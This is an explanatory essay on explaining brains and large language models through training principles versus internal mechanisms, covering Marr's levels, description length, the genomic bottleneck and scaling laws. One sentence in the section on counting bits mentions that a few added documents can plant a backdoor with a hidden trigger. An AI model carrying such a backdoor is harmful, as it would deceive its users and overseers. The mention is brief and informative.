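# Explaining Brains and Large Language Models by Their Principles and by Their Mechanisms

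## Two ways to explain a brain or a trained network

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to produce their answers. Its core is an artificial neural network, a very large number of connected units that each do simple arithmetic. Training on examples adjusts the strengths of the connections. A brain is also a network, made of nerve cells, and experience changes the connections between them. Researchers explain both kinds of system in two ways. They can describe what produced the system, meaning its overall design, the goal of its training, its learning rule and the experience it learned from. Or they can study the finished system to work out what its parts are, what each part does and how the parts together produce some behaviour.

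The process that produces an artificial network is far easier to describe than the network itself. In February 2026 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published a 200-line program that trains a small language model and then runs it. Karpathy wrote in *microgpt* that the file holds "the full algorithmic content of what is needed" and that everything else is "just efficiency". *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), an admiring commentary, concedes that this may be an oversimplification, and commercial models do go through further stages of training. But the code for a real model is not much longer. Karpathy's earlier program *nanoGPT* has two main files of about 300 lines each. They can reproduce the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in about four days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

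Once training ends, anyone who has the model can read all 124 million of those numbers, but reading them does not help much. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, reported that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such networks process their inputs. They could point to the numbers and the elementary operations, but they could not say how a network tells a cat from a dog. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already pointed out that a researcher can know an artificial network's full wiring, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole training history, and still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network. Researchers have since worked out the mechanisms behind some behaviours of some networks, but nobody can yet do this in general.

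### Neurons, weights and training

An artificial neuron, or unit, takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the unit's activation, which other units take as input. A weight sets how strongly one unit affects another, and a negative weight means that the first unit lowers the second's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as input. Karpathy's toy model has 4,192 parameters (the adjustable numbers, most of them weights), while large language models have billions or trillions.

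No one knows how to choose good weights in advance, so training starts from random ones. The program makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer and computes the loss, a number that is high when the prediction is bad. A learning rule then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next piece of text, averaged over many cases.

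According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's guide, the toy model trains on 32,000 names, one character at a time, with 27 possible symbols. A model that assigns equal probability to all 27 symbols has a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3, which is roughly where training begins. After 1,000 steps, the loss is about 2.37. Since e^2.37 is about 10.7, the model's uncertainty is then about the same as for a choice among eleven equally likely characters. The recipe for a network consists of its architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), its objective (the loss to reduce), its learning rule and its data.

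Modern language models use an architecture called the transformer, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes step by step. The program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and the lists pass through a series of blocks. In each block, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, so the numbers for "bat" shift towards sport if "baseball" came before. Between attention steps, layers of ordinary units process each list. The last step gives a probability for every possible next token.

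Artificial neurons are named after nerve cells, which they only loosely resemble. A nerve cell sends electrical signals to other nerve cells across junctions called synapses, and many forms of learning change how strongly a synapse transmits. Synaptic strength is therefore the closest thing in a brain to a weight.

In both fields, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. One well-known circuit in a language model completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its components detect that "John" has occurred twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. To test whether a component matters, researchers switch it off and see what changes, a method called ablation. In animals, they do the equivalent by making a lesion or temporarily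 silencing some of the cells. The results need careful interpretation because other components sometimes take over the work of the one switched off, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports.

### Principles, mechanisms and Marr's three levels

A principle-level explanation explains a system in terms of its architecture, objective, learning rule and training experience. A mechanism-level explanation describes the finished system's parts, what each does and how they interact to produce a behaviour.

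The contrast is older than modern AI. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) compared the study of perception with the study of bird flight. He wrote that nobody will understand flight by studying only feathers, because making sense of feathers requires aerodynamics. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use the example to distinguish explaining why birds can fly, by describing how a wing generates lift, from explaining how they fly, by describing how feathers, muscles and bones work together.

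Marr distinguished three levels. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level concerns the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. His example was a cash register. It performs addition, which is the right operation because it fits what shoppers expect of a bill, such as that the order of the goods should not matter and that buying nothing should cost nothing. The procedure might be to add digits from right to left and carry, as taught in school, and the machinery might be cogs or transistors. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so that knowing one seldom determines the others, and he gave priority to the computational level.

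Mechanism-level explanation covers Marr's two lower levels. Principle-level explanation overlaps with his top level but is wider, because his computational theory leaves out how the system acquired its solution. Two networks that learn to predict text, one from novels and the other from legal contracts, face the same kind of problem, but they have different training histories and so different principle-level explanations. Architecture is harder to classify, because it belongs to the principles in that a designer fixes it before training, but it is also part of the trained network.

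A principle-level explanation can predict a system's behavior without examining its internal workings. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an example. McCoy and colleagues (2024) predicted from the training objective alone that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that ought to be irrelevant. When they asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. The training objective explains this odd pattern of errors, but not which parts of GPT-4 do the counting or how they do it.

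Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that we do know how these networks work, since we designed and built them and know what they are for and what function we ask them to approximate. They add that all sorts of computational systems behave in ways nobody can predict, and that talk of mystery mostly helps to sell AI. They are right that "understanding" is not a technical term here and that much of the talk is loose. But the knowledge they list belongs to the top and bottom levels of Marr's scheme and leaves out the procedure in between. An engineer who designs a cash register chooses that procedure too, whereas nobody chose the one a trained network follows, which depends on weights set by training. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models keep showing abilities that researchers fail to predict from objective, data and architecture,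 which should not happen so often if knowing the design were enough.

### What a mechanism has to explain

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that researchers who study the insides of trained networks have many results but little agreement about basic concepts. Philosophers of science have an older account of mechanisms, developed mainly for biology. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce the same change from a starting condition to a final one. Their standard example is signalling across a synapse. The first cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing that cell's voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, drifting and binding are activities.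 If the mechanism is written as A→B→C, a complete description must include what happens at each arrow, and any arrow that nobody can fill in is a gap in the explanation.

This is a demanding standard, and plenty of successful science fails to meet it. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), separates models that merely describe a regularity from models that explain it. Ptolemy's circles upon circles predicted where the planets would appear in the night sky without explaining why planets move. Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen gives off is

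λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4),

where λ is the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and n is a whole number above 2. Put in n = 3 and out comes 6,562, the red line of hydrogen. Nothing in the formula refers to the atom. Craver's reason for caring about the difference is practical: someone who knows the mechanism can say what would happen if conditions changed, and when the regularity would break down.

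Craver's most contested example is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Their equations reproduce many electrical properties of nerve cells, but Craver says they regarded the model as a description, because they did not know what in the cell membrane made it behave that way. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* argues that the model leaves out molecules on purpose and explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events. The disagreement matters for networks with billions of weights, because if leaving out detail can be part of a good explanation, a mechanism-level account of such a network need not mention every weight. Craver can accept a good deal of this, since he allows models to omit what is irrelevant to their purpose, but he insists that the parts they do include be real.

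He therefore also distinguishes "how-possibly" models, which show how something could work, from "how-actually" models, which show how it does work. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) applies this distinction to language models as theories of human language. A model that learns grammar without built-in rules is evidence that such learning is possible, but not yet evidence that children learn that way.

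The same demand becomes more exact when the network itself is being explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask that an explanation match the network's intermediate activations at each layer as well as its final outputs, because a different procedure might give the same outputs. Craver also warns that words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can stand in for an activity that nobody has identified, and that people who forget this have only the illusion of an explanation.

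### Four senses of "intractable"

People who say nobody could ever work out the mechanism of a brain or a large network may mean any of four things.

They may mean that the mechanism has no short description. The usual measure is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces an object exactly. A telephone directory has a long description because no rule connects names with numbers, so any program that prints it must contain nearly all of it. Lillicrap and Kording contrast noughts and crosses, where three rules are enough to avoid losing although 255,168 different games are possible, with Go, where nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position without searching ahead. A short program could in principle evaluate any position by searching every continuation, but it would never finish. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks with broad abilities are even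 harder to compress. If so, any short account of such a network will have to be an approximation.

A mechanism can also have a short description that takes too much computation to find. For example, a machine might print an endless stream of digits from a simple formula and a secret twenty-digit starting number. The formula and starting number fit on one line and describe the machine completely. But an outsider who knows the formula, and has no better method than trying each starting number, faces 10²⁰ candidates. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. Here the obstacle is the search, and a faster computer or a better algorithm could remove it.

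In other cases, the evidence fits more than one mechanism. For example, a sealed pocket calculator that adds whole numbers may work in decimal or in binary. Someone who can only type in sums and read the answers cannot find out which, because both methods give the same answers. They would need another kind of evidence, such as a look inside the case. Every number in a trained network can be inspected, but how far that settles which mechanism the network uses is a separate and harder question.

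Finally, it may be possible to write the mechanism down in full even though no person can hold it in mind. Marr's example was a computer running the fast Fourier transform, a standard procedure for splitting a signal into its frequencies. A transistor-by-transistor account of the run would be finite and correct, but nobody would learn from it what the computer was doing. Craver expects the same of any ideally complete description of a biological mechanism, because people can follow only so many interactions at once. Marr's computer can still be understood, because the procedure itself can be described in about a page. Where no such higher-level account exists, the difficulty depends on the reader, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that a superhuman AI might understand a network that people cannot. The difficulty comes from interdependence as well as length. A reader can use one entry in a long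 telephone directory without knowing the others, but the effect of one weight in a network depends on a great many other weights.

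## How a short recipe yields a system with no short description

A few hundred lines of code can train a network whose finished weights nobody can summarise. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording proposed an explanation for this and drew a conclusion about brains from it. They start from the claim that, so far at least, people have only really understood things they could describe compactly. The training code is compact enough to understand. It fits in a few pages, students can learn it in a course, and engineers who know it can write variants that solve new problems. The trained weights have no known compact description, and the question is whether we should expect anyone to find one.

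Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses well, but Go has more than 10 to the power 10⁴⁸ possible games. Even if players considered only 100 moves at each of 800 turns, there would be 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, possible games. A piece of advice that ruled out half of those would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹, and narrowing them to a single game would take more than 5,000 pieces of advice, each halving what was left. No short list of rules captures most of what there is to know about playing Go, because the rules it leaves out still contain a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, largely without success.

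A system as versatile as a person should be harder to compress than one that only plays Go, since people can both play Go and recognise cats. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody is born knowing this, and no general principle implies it. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and know many such facts about each. Some abilities, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns, have compact models because the part of the world they deal with is simple. But most of the information in a capable system comes from a world that cannot be compressed. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

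Physicists can predict a great deal about a gas from its temperature and pressure, without listing the state of every atom. Many neuroscientists hope for a description of the brain at a similar middle level, but Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison fails. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and none keeps a trace of its past for long, whereas each nerve cell may be unique, with a memory that in effect goes back to the animal's birth. They accept that a rough model of eye movement, for example, could be useful. But they rule out a compact model that performs a complicated task as well as the brain does, because it would have to contain all the knowledge of the world that the task needs.

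### Counting the bits

Description length makes "compact" exact. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write the description length of x as K(x), and note that the choice of programming language changes it by at most a constant that does not depend on x. They also give a rule about computation. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

because anyone who has short programs for x and f can run one after the other. Training is a computation too. It takes the data and a random seed, which is a starting number from which the program generates all its "random" choices, and turns them into weights. So

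K(weights) ≤ code + seed + data + c,

with each item measured in bits.

This holds only if the same inputs always give exactly the same weights, and normally they do not. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and different graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences by fixing the order of every sum and computing each random number directly from the seed and its position. Anyone can replay any step of their model's training on an ordinary computer and get the same bits. Their model, Open-1B, is small, but the method can be used for large models too. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its large V4 model deterministic from end to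 end.

Open-1B therefore allows a worked comparison. Karpathy's nanochat, which trains a small chatbot from start to finish, is a fair guide to the length of the code. Willison (2025) puts it at around 8,000 lines, which is about 0.3 megabytes at forty characters a line. The software libraries that such code calls are much bigger, but they are the same for every model, so they belong in the constant. Open-1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token of training text takes 17 bits.

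| Part | How it is counted | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Code | about 8,000 lines, with nanochat as a guide | 0.3 MB |
| Seed | the number 42 | under 1 byte |
| Training data | 400 billion tokens at 17 bits each | 850 GB |
| Trained weights | 1.61 billion numbers at 16 bits each | 3.2 GB |

The recipe is about ten thousand times smaller than the weights if the data is left out, and more than 260 times larger if it is included. Even with the text compressed, the full recipe is much larger than the weights. Open-1B's final loss of 2.58 on text it had not trained on corresponds to 3.7 bits per token, so a compressor as good as the model would need about 186 GB. The proportions are similar for larger models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of a model with 32 billion weights, which read 5.5 trillion tokens in the first stage of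 its training. At the same number of bytes per weight and per token, its weights take up 64 GB and that text takes up nearly 12,000 GB.

The bound is only an upper limit on K(weights), and for Open-1B it is a weak one, because simply listing the weights takes 3.2 GB. The true figure may be far lower. Most of the model's layers do their arithmetic with weights rounded to 8 bits, so a working copy needs only about 2.1 GB. It is reasonable to guess that a given network has no short description, but no one can prove it. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which says that every formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand, such that the system cannot prove K(x) exceeds it for any particular x.

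People who say they understand the recipe, then, have replaced the data with a summary. For Open-1B the summary fits on one line: 67% general web pages, 13% educational web pages, 12% computer code and 8% science and mathematics. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this, saying that even reading out every image and label in a training set would not convey it in any meaningful way. But the summary can omit things that matter. A list of percentages would not reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, yet Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few added documents are enough to plant one.

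### The genome and the brain

The same accounting applies to brains. The human genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits a letter comes to the 6 × 10⁹ bits that Lillicrap and Kording give as an upper limit. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, put the number of synapses in the brain at over 100 trillion, or 10¹⁴. One bit per synapse would be about 17,000 times what the genome can hold, and a wiring list needs more than that, since picking out one cell among ten billion takes 33 bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the cortex alone would need at least 10¹⁵ bits, five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome contains. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to list its wiring in full. A table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons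 takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome could hold 200 million.

Anthony Zador, one of the paper's authors, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The human genome cannot list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for making them. Some rules are very short, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which lays out a grid of any size. But a grid does not perform any particular task, and many animals have skills from birth. Spiders build webs without being taught, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions turtles that head for the sea as soon as they hatch. Could a small set of rules wire up a network that already does something difficult?

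Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with two artificial networks. A large one did the task, and a small one, representing the genome, generated the large one's weights. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label, and the small network computed the weight of each connection from the labels of the two connected neurons. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, replaced the large network's weights with this imperfect reproduction, and repeated the cycle.

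On handwritten digits, the large network had about 600,000 weights and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A small network with about 2,000 weights, 322 times fewer, could generate weights for the large network that gave 94% accuracy before any further training. At 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was 79%, compared with 10% for guessing. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the small network had encoded more than their overall spread. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% for a fully trained network.

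A network can therefore need far less information than its number of weights suggests, so a large network is not necessarily a complex one. But the procedure selected networks for being compressible, so an ordinary trained network might not shrink as far. The compression factor was also only a few hundred, well short of the hundred thousand or more that the cortex would need. Evolution could have found better rules than these experiments did, but learning presumably supplies much of the remaining information.

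The genome is also an incomplete program. As *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* argues, "encoding" is a metaphor, because a gene yields its usual protein only in a cell with the right resources. In terms of description length, the egg and its surroundings are the computer that runs the program, and nobody knows how large a constant they add to the length. An adult brain also reflects a lifetime of experience and many chance events during growth. An exact description would have to record every such event that left a trace, including the many that don't affect what the brain can do.

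### Short programs with no shortcut

Go does not fit very well with Lillicrap and Kording's account, which traces the complexity of trained networks to the world. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned without any human games. As Finzi and colleagues note, the rules of the game and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both simple to describe, and the program produced its own training data by playing against itself. If engineers made such a training run exactly repeatable, a few pages of code and a random seed would completely describe the weights. The network would still be large, superhuman and as hard to read as before. So a network can be hard to understand even when its description length is small. Getting from the short description to the weights is slow, because the only known way is to carry out the training.

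Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this in the 1980s. The logical depth of an object is the time that its shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A string of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and prints it. An object is deep only if a short program must run for a long time to produce it. Training Open-1B took 28 days on 48 processors and about 4 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Its weights are deep in Bennett's sense if no equally short program can produce them from the data much faster.

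Stephen Wolfram's related idea, computational irreducibility, concerns prediction. A process is irreducible if nobody can find out its result with much less work than running it. Wolfram's best-known example is a cellular automaton called rule 30. It works on a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and computes a new row from the old one. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour was 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was 1. From a single 1 surrounded by zeros, the rows grow like this:

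1
111
11001
1101111
110010001

The left edge soon settles into a regular pattern, but the middle column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and so on) looks random. Finding its millionth entry by running the rule takes about a trillion cell updates, and Wolfram conjectured that no method needs substantially less work. You can't tell from a rule's length whether a shortcut exists. Rule 90 is also simple, making a cell 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, but a formula gives any of its cells directly from the row and position.

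Even when the details are irreducible, some features of a process may be easy to predict. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, a few rules give rise to small patterns that travel across the grid and collide in regular ways. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer with unlimited time could just run the rules, while one with limited time does better to learn the kinds of object and how they behave. They turn this into a measure. Among all programs P that run within a time limit, take the one that minimises

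|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record whatever P fails to predict. The length of the winning program, which they call epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can use.

On this measure, the useful description of a system can be longer than the rules that generate it. A catalogue of the objects that appear in the Game of Life, for example, takes more bits than the game's rules. But a long computation need not create such structure. The output of a good pseudorandom generator provably has almost none and looks like pure noise to any fast observer. The proof that large amounts of structure exist is much weaker. It assumes that certain functions are hard to invert, as cryptographers believe, and even then guarantees only that the amount of structure grows with the logarithm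 of the data's size. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network's weights contain mostly usable structure or mostly accidental detail.

Training runs have predictable features too. Donaghy and colleagues found that Open-1B's loss on unseen text roughly followed 3.44 × T^−0.05, where T is the number of tokens read, in billions. At 400 billion tokens the formula gives 2.55, and the measured value was 2.58. They fitted its two constants after the month-long run had finished, so the formula summarises the loss curve rather than forecasting it, though theories of training try to supply forecasts. Like the temperature of a gas, it describes the whole system very well but doesn't describe the individual parts.

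### Fitting the world without finding its rule

Hasson and colleagues argue that brains and artificial networks both learn by adjusting huge numbers of connections until they fit the data, without looking for a compact mechanism or discovering the rules behind the data. They call this direct fit and compare it to evolution, which shapes organisms to their surroundings with no understanding of either.

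Their demonstration uses a sine wave. They trained a network to predict y from x on 10,000 points scattered closely around the curve, all with x between −5 and 5. The network had 902 neurons and about 180,600 weights, whereas the curve has one free parameter. Within the training range, the network predicted new points as well as the true formula did, but its predictions failed when x was between −15 and −5 or between 5 and 15. It had learned to interpolate, that is, to place a new point among those it had seen. The researchers then replaced the curve beyond the original range with an arbitrary wiggle from a random process and trained the same kind of network on the full range. The network fitted the wiggle just as well, while the sine formula was useless there.

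Hasson and colleagues conclude that a scientist who finds something like a sine function inside such a network has found what the experimenter put into the data. They worry that neuroscientists who use simple, controlled stimuli make this mistake with brains. They also stress how much depends on the data. In a 2016 experiment, researchers trained a network to label photographs, then trained it again with the same architecture, objective and learning rule but randomly shuffled labels. Both versions learned their training examples almost perfectly, but only the one trained on true labels could label new photographs.

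This account differs from Lillicrap and Kording's on where the trouble comes from. The sine wave is about as compressible as anything in the world can be, yet the network used 180,600 weights to fit it. We can therefore infer little from size alone about how complicated the world or the network's behaviour is, since "sin x, between −5 and 5" describes that behaviour accurately in a few words. One demonstration on one curve cannot establish that networks never find rules. The claim is also difficult to test for large models, because once a model has trained on trillions of tokens, almost any success might count as interpolation unless someone can say in advance where the training range ends.

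### Stored facts and the processing that reads them

There is a gap in the argument from incompressible knowledge to incomprehensible networks. A dictionary of 100,000 words will not compress to a page, but the instructions for using it will. A network might likewise consist of a large store of facts, F, and a small program, A, that looks them up and combines them. In that case

K(weights) ≤ K(A) + K(F) + c.

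If the weights have no short description, A and F cannot both be small, but F could make up nearly all of the length. Researchers could then describe A in full and treat F as a table. The description of A would explain how the network works, but it would not be the compact working model that Lillicrap and Kording rule out, because it could not perform the task without the table.

Their own examples partly support this. What people know about balloons looks like a list of entries, and people may well recall that balloons are rubber the same way they recall that tables are wood. They also cite Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate that learning a language means storing about 1.5 megabytes of information, nearly all of it for word meanings and very little for grammar.

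Go and vision are harder to divide in this way. A strong player's judgement of a position does not look like a list of facts with a short procedure for reading them. Detecting a whisker is both a piece of knowledge about cats and a step in recognising one. If most of what a network does is like this, separating A from F will not help much, because A will be nearly as large as the whole.

Experiments could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could train a series of networks to answer the same kind of question about more and more invented people, from a thousand to a million, and find the parts of each network that retrieve a birthplace. If a small program reads a large store, those parts should stay about the same size as the store grows. If each fact comes with its own processing, both should grow. Researchers could also overwrite a single stored fact. If the program is shared, this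 should change every answer that depends on the fact, including answers that combine it with other facts, and no others. They could also let a small network consult documents while it works. If it then matched a large network on some task, the large network's extra weights were probably serving as memory there. If it still fell short, as one might expect in Go, the difference would lie in the processing.

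In the genomic bottleneck experiments, Shuvaev and colleagues took the small networks that generated weights for the photograph task and used them to initialize a network that had to read house numbers. The generated weights helped in the first two layers, but in the last two they made learning slower than random starting weights did. In that network, at least, the early layers did processing useful for both tasks, while the late layers were specific to one. Transferring weights from handwritten digits to pictures of clothing, in a simpler network, gave no benefit.

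Making a network smaller does not necessarily make it readable. Engineers can prune a network, deleting weights that matter little, or distil it, training a small network to copy a large one's outputs. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did not readily shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the shrunken versions were no easier for people to understand. Even networks that recognise handwritten digits were hard to translate into a form people could read. Compactness may not be what readers need. In a short reply, *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) compare an imagined model with 1,000 weights to 10,000 lines of code, and say that people would still understand the code better because they can trace how each line affects the rest. Lillicrap and Kording's own standard for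 success also involves more than size. They suggest that with a good enough language for describing trained networks, an engineer could write a powerful network directly, without training it, as people have done by hand for some small tasks.

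## What learning theory can predict about trained networks

Reading the code that trains a network does not tell anyone what training will produce, even though the code is compact enough that Lillicrap and Kording counted training as something people understand. Theorists have tried to predict the result mathematically. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) collect the findings so far in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and argue that a science is emerging from them.

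Simon and colleagues point out that nothing about training is hidden. Anyone who runs it knows the whole recipe and can record every weight at every step, which is more than most scientists can hope for in their own fields. But training is complex, because the weights all change at once and affect one another, and the data has no simple description. They therefore look for laws about aggregate quantities, such as the loss, rather than trying to follow individual weights.

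They offer five kinds of evidence that such laws exist. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Others become easier to analyse if one imagines them infinitely wide or deep. A few quantities measured in real networks follow simple equations. Theorists have worked out how some settings that engineers choose before training should change as a network grows. Finally, networks built differently often end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This last kind of evidence is the least settled, because how alike two networks look depends on how researchers measure similarity.

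Simon and colleagues call the theory "learning mechanics" and want it to be the physics of deep learning. In their analogy, mechanistic interpretability, which studies the mechanisms inside trained networks, would be the biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality would be the psychology. They hope learning mechanics can explain why training produces the mechanisms that interpretability researchers find, as evolution explains why animals have the organs they do.

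One small experiment shows how explanations by principles and by mechanisms might connect. A "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learned to copy a "teacher" with three. The experimenters multiplied the student's output by a constant, and the size of that constant determined whether the trained weights reflected the teacher's structure. When it was small, the weights had to grow a lot, and they clustered around the three directions that the teacher used. When it was large, tiny changes to the weights were enough to reduce the loss, so the weights stayed close to where they had started and revealed nothing about the teacher.

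### A network whose training has an exact solution

A linear network omits the nonlinear function that ordinary artificial neurons apply to their summed inputs. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found exact solutions for how a linear network with two layers of weights learns. A single layer could compute anything that these two can, but the two-layer network has nonlinear learning dynamics because the two layers' weights are multiplied together.

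Suppose the network learns the properties of various animals, with a separate input for each animal. The correlations between inputs and outputs can be split into independent patterns, by a standard method called singular value decomposition. Each pattern links one combination of animals to one combination of properties (birds, say, to wings and feathers), and has a strength s that reflects how much of the data it accounts for. Let v be the strength of the pattern's connections into the hidden layer and w the strength of its connections out. The network then reproduces the pattern with strength a = vw, and the error is ½(s − vw)². Gradient descent, the learning rule that moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error fastest, gives

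τ dv/dt = w(s − vw)

τ dw/dt = v(s − vw),

where t counts passes through the data and τ is one divided by the step size. If v and w start out small, they are nearly equal. Setting v = w and applying the product rule to a = vw gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow at first, when a is small, and slow again near the end, when s − a is small. Integrating from a starting value a0 gives

t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a0) / (a0(s − a))],

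and solving for a gives the whole course of learning:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a0).

The pattern reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a0 − 1). With a0 = 0.001, that is 1.04τ for a pattern of strength 4 and 3.45τ for one of strength 1. The strong pattern goes from 10% to 90% of its final strength between 0.76τ and 1.31τ, and the weak one does so between 2.35τ and 4.55τ. The error therefore drops, stays flat and drops again. These steps come from having two layers of weights. In a network with a single layer, a(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), and both patterns would be half learned at 0.69τ.

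The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the weights start out aligned with the patterns. Saxe and colleagues tested it on networks that started from small random weights. The data were 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching family tree. The formula matched the simulated linear networks well. It also matched a network with an ordinary nonlinear function reasonably well, though they warned that this match probably depended on the problem.

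Linear networks aren't used for difficult work, so the result is useful as a guide to what to look for in other networks. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. Even for linear networks, the solution gives the strength of each pattern over time but does not determine which hidden neurons carry it. That depends on the starting weights, and many arrangements of neurons give exactly the same product vw.

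### Scaling laws

For large language models, the most useful predictions come from equations fitted to experiments. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and described their final losses by

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as the data grows.

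The team used its results to build a model called Chinchilla, and the formula is often called the Chinchilla law. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β made the fit worse. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the formula to 117 training runs on computer code and found that the constants also change with the kind of text.

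| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same experiments | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.22 | 534 | 0.485 | 76 | 0.298 |

Engineers use the law to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.97. Doubling either the size or the data would lower this by about 0.017, so the split was about right. With the original constants, doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.025 and doubling the size by only 0.018, which is why those constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. Neither version includes the cost of running the trained model. Marin Community's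 *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), the documentation for an openly released model, notes that a smaller model trained for longer than the law recommends may be better for heavy use.

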